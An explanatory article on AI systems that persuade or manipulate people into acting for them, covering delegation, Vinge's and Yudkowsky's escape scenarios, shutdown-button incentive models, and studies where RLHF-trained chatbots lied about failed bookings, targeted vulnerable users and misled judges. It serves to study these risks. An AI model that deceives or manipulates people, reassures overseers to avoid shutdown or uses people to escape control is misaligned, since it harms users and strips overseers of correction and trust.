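# AI systems that persuade people to carry out tasks: incentives, influence and control

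## What does it mean for an AI system to get people to work for it?

In AI-to-human delegation, an artificial intelligence (AI) system assigns a task and a person carries it out, reversing the more familiar arrangement in which a person hands work to a machine. Examples range from an app that sends a driver to the next pickup to a still hypothetical system, far more intelligent than any human, that persuades people to provide what it needs.

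Most of the practical discussion concerns AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. For example, a program that compares flights, picks one and pays for it is an AI agent, but a chatbot that only lists flights is not. (Economists and lawyers use "agent" for any party that acts for another, so the full phrase avoids confusion.) The hypothetical case concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best people at nearly every mental task, including social ones. Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in a draft chapter that the word makes people imagine a machine that is brilliant at chess or mathematics but no better than anyone else at persuasion. He pointed out that social skill is as much a product of the brain as algebra is.

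Delegation means giving a task to someone else, with some freedom in how to do it. Research on delegation and AI is mostly about people delegating to machines. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when they do, defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) is slightly broader, treating any use of an AI agent that can act on outside systems as delegation, even booking a flight or paying by card.

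Software already delegates work to people in some industries. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes delegation from a person to an AI agent, from one AI agent to another, and from an AI agent to a person. Its current examples of software delegating to people are ride-hailing and logistics, where software assigns jobs, decides their order, sets targets and enforces rules of conduct. In other settings, AI agents delegate to people more often but hand over less. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, the direction of delegation "reverses repeatedly" in practical systems. The survey calls this escalation because the agent usually doesn't hand a whole job to a human. For example, an agent may stop to ask its user to log in or approve a purchase.

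In a hypothetical case with higher stakes, a city water utility uses an AI system as an adviser. The system reads the flow and pressure sensors, forecasts demand and writes recommendations to the staff. It tells an engineer to fit a remotely operated valve on a large main, explaining that the main has burst twice and that a crew currently has to drive out and close it by hand. These are good reasons, but the system might later come to operate the valve, and without it the system has no way to stop the water in that pipe. The valve may be the best thing for the city, or it may serve the system's own ends.

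The engineer can do several things here that the software cannot, most obviously physical work such as using a spanner. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand to AI agents in different occupations, used language models to grade the tasks. The models judged that AI agents could do at least a substantial part of 81.8% of managers' tasks and 78.3% of clerical workers' tasks. The figure was 17.4% for craft and related trades, and zero across 64 tasks for concrete placers and finishers. These grades are opinions, not measurements of anyone doing the tasks, and the models tied on nearly a third of them, so the decimals mean little. But the gap between office and building-site work is too wide for these weaknesses to explain.

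AI systems need people for more than physical work. The most common grade in the index went to tasks in which an AI agent could do much of the work but still needed a person for some step. Managers' tasks involve no physical work, yet they very rarely got the top grade, because the models left the decision with a human. In such cases, the software lacks standing. A person can sign a contract, hold a licence, answer for a mistake in court, open a bank account and pass an identity check. The engineer also has a badge, a password and the authority to approve a job, and the colleagues who control access to the pumping station will let in someone they know.

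*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that an AI agent can buy "physical presence, identity-dependent access, or social influence", and so get past the technical limits on its own software. A firewall between the advisory system and the valve controls doesn't stop the system from acting through an engineer who has legitimate access to both. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents that hire workers through online platforms such as Upwork, argues that by hiring people an AI agent gains all their physical capabilities, from driving a car to meeting someone face to face. "All" is too strong, because a hired worker can misunderstand, ask awkward questions or refuse. Still, the market exists, and one platform, RentAHuman, was set up for AI agents to hire people.

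### Where the worry came from

The idea that a machine might act through people predates any machine able to do so. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to far surpass human intellect would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People's safety would then depend on the machine's own advice.

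In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted that passage and saw the difficulty. He was arguing against Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free", given some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a master who spends one minute typing a question gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare for it.

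Vinge asserts this outcome more than he argues for it. More time to think does not supply missing facts, so a prisoner who knows little about the masters' affairs could think for decades without learning which of them has the key. The example also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, but it does not require the advice to be false. The masters might follow the advice, benefit from it, and later find that it had also made escape possible.

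Yudkowsky took up the theme in the finished version of his chapter, which appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering the objection that a fast mind is no great threat, because it can affect the world no faster than human hands will work for it. His reply included a sketch in which the system finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing laboratory work without knowing its purpose. Human hands are a stopgap in this story, which the system needs only until it has faster machinery of its own. The chapter also tells readers how to take such stories. Each added detail makes the whole less probable, though people often judge the detailed version more likely, and it is a fallacy to move from what a system could do to what it would do. (Yudkowsky also devised the AI-box experiment, a role-play about whether a confined AI could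 talk its way out.)

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. The system could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it favoured. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world's civilisation, so being more persuasive than the best human salesperson would not be enough.

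The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but no authority over mice. His doubt is fair, and how far it holds depends largely on how readily people do what a clever system tells them, since using people's labor and authority is one way a system could turn intelligence into power.

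In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) looked at existing products and noted that AI systems were already persuading people to buy things, watch videos and click on search results. They added that systems may persuade in practice even when nobody explicitly designed them to.

### Five routes to a person's cooperation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Vinge's prisoner uses advice, and Yudkowsky's sketch includes payment, blackmail and a false story. With the plain request, that makes five ways for a system to get a person to act. They differ in what they require of the system and in what the person ends up knowing.

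To pay someone for work, a system needs money it can spend, a way to find a worker and a way to check that the work was done. At the utility, the system would hire an outside contractor to fit a specific valve at a given address for a set fee. The contractor knows the task and the price, but the deal doesn't require the client to explain what the valve is for, and the contractor may not even know that the client is software.

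An AI system that asks people to do a task needs only a way to reach them and some reason for them to agree, which may be no more than habit or a job description. People who act on a request often have only a vague idea why they are doing the task. An engineer who gets forty tickets a week from the maintenance software, for example, will probably close most of them without wondering who decided that the work was necessary.

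Advice, in the strict sense, is a recommendation made for the benefit of someone who has a decision to make, with reasons they can weigh. For its advice to work, the system must have knowledge, or at least a reputation for it, and the engineer must believe that its recommendations are meant to serve the utility's goals. An engineer who fits the valve on the system's advice knows the reasons given and regards the decision as their own.

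Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to get a result, either by lying or by selectively presenting true facts. To do this, the system needs a working model of what the engineer believes and what they would do if they believed something else. It might invent a third burst, or report the two real ones and leave out that a crew replaced the whole length of pipe last year. Either way, the engineer has reasons to act, as with honest advice, but does not know what is wrong with them. Security specialists call deception aimed at gaining access or approval social engineering, a term that also covers pressure.

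Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off. It requires leverage, such as a secret or control over something the person needs, and the person must believe the threat. Coercion is hard to hide from its target. An engineer who is told that private messages will go to the whole office unless they fit the valve knows that something is badly wrong, and can report it to a manager or the police.

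People who act for pay or under threat generally know that they are serving somebody else's purpose. People who act on a system's advice, or because it has deceived them, think they are serving their own purpose or their employer's, and they may be unable to tell whether they have been advised or deceived. A system can also combine these methods, for example by offering a fair wage while giving a false account of what the work is for. Manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, overlaps with several of these methods, and philosophers disagree about where it begins.

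### Whose task is it?

Knowing how an AI system gets people to do a task is little help in working out where the task came from. Discussions of AI systems that use people often treat three situations as the same, though they have little in common.

Sometimes the system passes on its user's task. For example, the utility's head of operations decides that the main should have a remote valve and tells the system to arrange it, and the system sends the engineer an order. A human has chosen both the goal and the means. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that both the user and the AI agent might count as agents under the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. They would form a chain of command, each passing the task down.

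In other cases someone gives the system a task and the system chooses to use people for it. The head of operations asks only for smaller losses from burst mains, and the system plans to get the remote valve fitted through the engineer. No person chose this method, and the head of operations may not have expected it to involve giving staff extra work. A routine example is ride-hailing, where the firm wants its passengers collected and dispatch software decides which driver to send.

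In the remaining situation, the one Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, a system uses people for ends nobody gave it. A system has ends of its own, in this sense, if its actions keep converging on a result that no one asked for, whether or not it has wishes or feelings. Yudkowsky's draft compares a system that steers towards a result to a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city: the visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict the destination. The utility's adviser would have an end of its own if, without anyone at the utility asking for this, it recommended month after month whatever added to the equipment within its reach, whether or not the leaks went down.

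A report that an AI agent has hired somebody doesn't show whether the agent was passing on a person's task, choosing its own means to a goal a person set, or pursuing a goal of its own. The message the engineer received, which argues for a valve, could have come from any of the three. Honesty doesn't distinguish them, because a fraudster can have a system pass on a task that consists of lying, while a system with its own goals could pay for work it describes accurately. Damage doesn't distinguish them either, since a poor choice of means to an ordinary goal can flood a street. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out who set the goal and how the system arrived at its recommendation.

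## Why would an AI system have a reason to influence people?

An AI system has an incentive to influence people when changing their beliefs or choices would raise its score on an objective it pursues or is trained on. In this sense, a chess program has an incentive to take an undefended queen, whether or not it wants anything. The incentive can come from a goal that people can help or hinder, or from training in which developers reward whatever people approve of.

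### Goals that need other people

The argument from goals is best known from stories in which a machine takes over the world, but it applies just as well to a water main. It has four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how much they improve the chances of some goal.
2. For many goals, the chances are better if particular people help, give permission or stay out of the way.
3. What those people do depends partly on what they believe and want, and the system's messages can change both.
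4. Nothing in the goal counts against changing people's minds heavily enough to cancel the gain.

If all four conditions hold, the system will tend to send messages that persuade people. At the water utility, the goal is to lose less water from burst mains, and only the engineer can fit the valve, so making the engineer more willing to fit it serves the goal. Either honest advice or trickery could do this. The argument extends to manipulation only where honest reasons fail and something else would work. Such cases are not rare, since people often turn down good advice.

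The most important permission an AI system needs from people is permission to keep running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines what it would take for an AI system to accept correction from its programmers. It considers a system that maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Suppose the programmers got the numbers wrong and want to change them. The change would score badly on the current numbers, because the system would then stop working towards the outcomes they favour. The system therefore does better by preventing the change, for example by convincing the programmers that nothing is wrong. Telling the system what the programmers really meant does not help, because its numbers stay the same.

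One formal model includes a shutdown button. The system acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the system acts again. As an invented example, suppose the system's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press it. The average is 5. Now suppose the system diverts some effort to reassuring the programmers, which lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. The average rises to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so the system has a reason to reassure the programmers even though doing so contributes nothing to the work.

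The obvious fix is to give the system more credit for shutting down. With these figures, the system still gains by reassuring the programmers until the credit reaches 7.75. But if the credit goes above 10.25, and the system can raise the chance of a press to 90% for the same loss of 1, it gains by alarming the programmers so that they press the button. Soares and colleagues proved that there are thresholds of both kinds. In the simplest version, a value between them removes both incentives, but they found no design that met all their requirements. They also doubted that a penalty for deception would make the fourth premise false, because the system would then gain by finding ways to influence people's beliefs that weren't covered by the penalty's definition of deception.

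*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a document from the institute where Soares worked, makes the strongest version of the claim, that most goals would give a system incentives to deceive or manipulate its operators. "Most" here means most of the goals a system could have, but what matters is which goals training is likely to produce.

A deeper objection is that a trained system may have no stable goals. The proofs concern systems that maximise expected utility, and a language model may not do this. It will write a sales pitch for a valve and then criticise the pitch if the user asks. If no ranking of outcomes carries over from one conversation to the next, the system has no lasting goals to protect from its programmers.

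This objection is strong against the idea of a machine that hides its real aims for years, but weaker against ordinary cases. An AI agent instructed to cut water losses has a goal for as long as the job lasts, and the four premises require only that. Training can also produce manipulation without any goal. An algorithm that keeps whatever behaviour earned a high score will keep manipulation if it scored well, much as some orchids, which can't plan anything, have evolved flowers that fool wasps.

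### Scores that depend on approval

Developers usually shape how a chatbot responds through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to continue text, and have it write two answers to the same question. A person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. They use this model because people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can add other rewards, such as one for code that passes a test, but the basic method rewards answers that people are likely to approve of.

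A judge approves of some right answers and some wrong ones, so the overall approval rate is:

(share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)

Suppose the utility's system gives the right recommendation 60% of the time, and engineers approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 70% of all recommendations (54% plus 16%). If the system gets better at hydraulics and is right 70% of the time, the approval rate rises to 75%. If it gets no better at hydraulics but words its wrong recommendations so well that engineers approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 78%. An algorithm that optimizes only the approval rate will favor the second change.

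Persuasion also weakens the reward for becoming more accurate. At the start, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by half a point. Once the wrong recommendations have become more convincing, it raises approval by only 0.3 points, and if they were as convincing as the right ones, it would not raise approval at all. A system that is already right 95% of the time would gain only one point of approval by making its wrong recommendations more convincing to the same degree. The incentive to persuade is greatest where the work is hard and the judge is bad at checking it.

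### A test with arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out a test for such incentives that needs no figures. It uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which each arrow means "affects". One point in the drawing is the system's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. For the valve, part of the drawing looks like this:

the system's recommendation → the engineer's belief about the valve → the engineer's approval → the system's reward

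The system can have an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. The engineer's belief lies on such a path. The recommendation might also leave the engineer with a low opinion of 1950s pipe-laying. If that opinion doesn't affect approval or anything else that affects the reward, the change is a side effect, and the system has no incentive to cause it.

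Formally, the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive if it could change its expected reward by using its decision to set the engineer's belief while everything else the decision affects stayed the same. This must hold under every optimal policy (every best possible rule for choosing). Their theorem shows that there can be no incentive if the drawing has no path. If there is a path, some set of figures that fits the drawing produces an incentive, though the real figures may not. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

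The test also shows that the argument from goals and the argument from approval are closely related. Suppose the utility stops rewarding approval and instead rewards lower water losses, which it measures with meters. The path now runs from the recommendation to the engineer's belief, then to the fitted valve, the water losses and the reward. The belief is still on the path because the engineer still has to fit the valve. Researchers have designed objectives meant to cut such paths, including those in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

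The test is very sensitive and flags both an adviser that informs the engineer and one that misleads the engineer, since both work through the same belief. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, and its result depends on the arrows in the diagram being correct. It also describes the best possible policy for a given reward, which real training may never reach.

### A judge whose preferences can change

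So far the judge has had fixed preferences and could only be wrong about the facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In its model, the system's actions can also change a person's reward function, the rule by which the person rates what happens.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two steps and to a positive number from the third step on. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result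 for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change.

Replacing the running total with a single judgment from Bob at the end, when he has seen everything, makes matters worse. Bob then judges after he has been converted, so the system has a reason to convert him even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this arrangement, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

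Using Bob's original preferences throughout also causes a problem. If Bob was already a believer when the developers recorded his preferences, the system will work to keep him one, and will lead him back if he ever has doubts. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it, even though one that looks further ahead may not.

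The paper compares eight such objectives and finds a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would object to. Others are so cautious that in many cases the only acceptable action is to do nothing. Choosing a different formula is not enough to solve the problem, because the same figures can describe good or bad influence. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated them at first but later loved them, the figures would be the same, but most people would think the system had done him a favour.

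### What happened when the judges were users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot directly on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

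In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, about a temptation such as drugs or theft. When the researchers made all the users reward encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and still encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without the hints.

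The safeguards worked badly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

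This is the best available evidence for the reply about goals. Nobody gave the chatbot the aim of manipulating anyone, and it behaved well almost all the time at first. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its answer. The main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment shows what training does with such users, but not how many real people would rate a chatbot that way.

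Five months later OpenAI accidentally ran something like the experiment on its customers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

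Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. That reaction was poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether it pleases them. The episode is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, since several things changed at once and the company has published no comparison that separates them.

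### What happened when the judges were paid to check

Users rate chatbots casually and often can't check the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people whose job was to be accurate. They recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students to judge computer programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were correct. They did not know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

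RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points in three set-ups, while accuracy hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the passage task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The models had learned to invent or pick out supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. In programming, they wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try.

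*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes problems in the code behind results that for a while looked like proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead careful people. In the passage task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, so the model in training usually had no way to find the right one. The reward model was never given the story at all, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

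Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. In the one set-up they re-ran, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They did not repeat the part with human judges or re-run the programming task, though they found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the story imitated real judges, who have no time to read long sources. The team stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

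The critics have the stronger argument on the main point. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by sounding right, so the original set-up almost guaranteed the result. The approval calculation predicts this, and it also predicts what happened after the repair, when the model could be right and earned a high score for it. The narrower finding that still matters is that, under poor conditions, RLHF produced wrong answers that fooled people who were trying to catch them, although nobody involved had intended this. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often standard training with paid annotators leads models to do so.

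Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF should make a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they compared answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Whether agreement becomes more likely depends on whether agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards than correcting ones.

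A small bias can grow substantially in this way. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.2 in the usual kind of reward model. A model that previously agreed with the false belief half the time would then agree 73% of the time with β at 5, and 88% with β at 10. A model that previously agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3% and 7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was initially uncertain, which are often the ones where people most need an independent opinion. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts they tested.

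Some apparent flattery may be a mistake in weighing evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that a model partly treats the user's statement as evidence, like everything else in the prompt, and gives it too much weight. When a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contrary claim from a source that seemed reliable, models sided more often with the source, whereas a model that only flattered would have sided with the user. If this is right, a model can agree with people too readily without having learned to seek their approval, and training it to stop may make it worse at using what people tell it.

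### When the operator wants the influence

These incentives don't have to belong to the system. Suppose the company that runs the utility's advisory software also makes valves. The company earns money if the software's recommendation convinces the engineer to buy them. It would have this incentive even if the software had no goals and its developers had never trained it on approval. The company could instruct the software to promote its valves, or train it on sales figures without specifying how to make the sales.

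In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested training of that kind on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning messages. In the method that usually worked best, the two models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A further model checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind before and after training by this method.

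| Problem in the message | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

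Most of the figures went up, but the changes are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, about three percentage points, and Llama improved on the same measure. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the paper's tables show that these came from two different training methods. With the simpler method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no gain in sales.

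The audience was artificial, but the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Harmful messages increased even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. A valve company could sincerely ask its software for honest recommendations and still get more dishonest ones because it rewarded the software for sales.

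## What separates advice from manipulation?

An incentive to influence the engineer can lead a system to explain the burst records fairly or to misrepresent them, so finding the incentive doesn't show whether the system advised or manipulated the engineer. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. Both are easier to recognise than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, lists ten tactics that fall in between, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgement. All ten could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

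### Philosophical accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone want a Coke, though the real effect is almost certainly much weaker. Taken literally, the account excludes nearly every other kind of manipulation. People who give in to a guilt trip, for example, have usually thought about it. A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, but this covers too much. Most smokers learn nothing new from a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet, and a smart suit is poor evidence of what a job applicant is usually like, yet few people would call either manipulative.

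Another account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a false belief or another faulty state of mind, such as unfounded suspicion or excessive guilt. Iago, for example, convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful and stirs up a jealousy that the facts don't justify. But this account doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what the teenager wants and why the teenager is nagging.

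Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. This account doesn't easily explain Iago, who poses as a friend and hardly needs to apply pressure. Most of its defenders therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

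Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If the drinker gives in after friends parade martinis in front of them, the friends have behaved badly but haven't manipulated anyone, because the drinker could see what they were doing and take it into account. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober, that is manipulation, even though the articles are accurate and the result is good, because other people arranged a decision that felt independent to the drinker.

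Guilt trips and nagging happen in the open, which is an obvious objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know they are under pressure either can't resist, in which case it is coercion, or can resist and have simply acted for bad reasons. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this unconvincing. He gives the example of a woman who works in online marketing and starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation whenever the customer spots it. Susser and colleagues can answer this point with their separate term "manipulative practices", which covers strategies that a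 reasonable person would expect to succeed. But the term doesn't help with the adverts, which worked even though the woman understood them.

Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. Manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it. This definition covers Iago, the teenager and the adverts, but it also covers telling a joke to cheer up a friend. Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children.

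The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to account for both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. People who are tricked get the facts wrong or react with the wrong emotion, and people under pressure act against their own better judgement. But giving in to nagging may not always be a mistake, since someone who buys a phone to stop the nagging might reasonably decide that a peaceful evening is worth the money.

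### Definitions written for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four features of manipulation from this literature: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. At the water utility, the system would have intent, not just an incentive, if it chose its message because of what the message would make the engineer do. The influence would be covert to the extent that the engineer didn't know how the system was trying to change their mind, and harmful if it left the engineer or the city worse off.

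They found a problem with using each feature in a definition. An incentive isn't enough, because a system may never act on it, and it isn't strictly necessary, because an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance. They thought covertness was probably necessary, but a person can be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that there is a system at all, and it isn't clear which of these matters. What counts as harm depends on contested values. Some researchers have tried to avoid that problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include software that picks maths exercises to improve pupils' knowledge.

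*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies the terms "rationally persuasive" and "manipulative" to a system's outputs rather than to the system itself. Both kinds of output are likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs do this through "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative outputs exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to make their own decisions.

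How an influence works can be judged separately from how it turns out. Persuasion through good reasons can lead to harm, as when someone persuades a parent to cook a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues regard the process of manipulation as a harm even when the outcome is good, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide. A test that measures only outcomes can't capture this distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on the risks of leading models, treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, an engineer who changed their mind after reading an accurate burst record would count just as much as one who had read a forged record.

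Measuring only the process, by contrast, does not reliably show how much a model influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measured changes in what people believed and did. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes.

### Can a trained system intend anything?

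Many definitions of manipulation between people require intent. Susser and colleagues require it because people expect accidents and natural causes to affect their choices, but don't expect someone to interfere secretly. A definition for AI that left out intent would cover too much. For example, a system may randomly try a harmful message once during training and never use it again. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call that manipulation.

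One proposed definition of intent makes no claim about consciousness. It says that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. It is hard to find out whether a system is doing this. Another proposal says that a system intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited. For the valve, the first two conditions are easy to check. The other two depend on what the system predicts and what counts as a benefit to it. A language model has no readable list of predictions or goals, and its written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to them.

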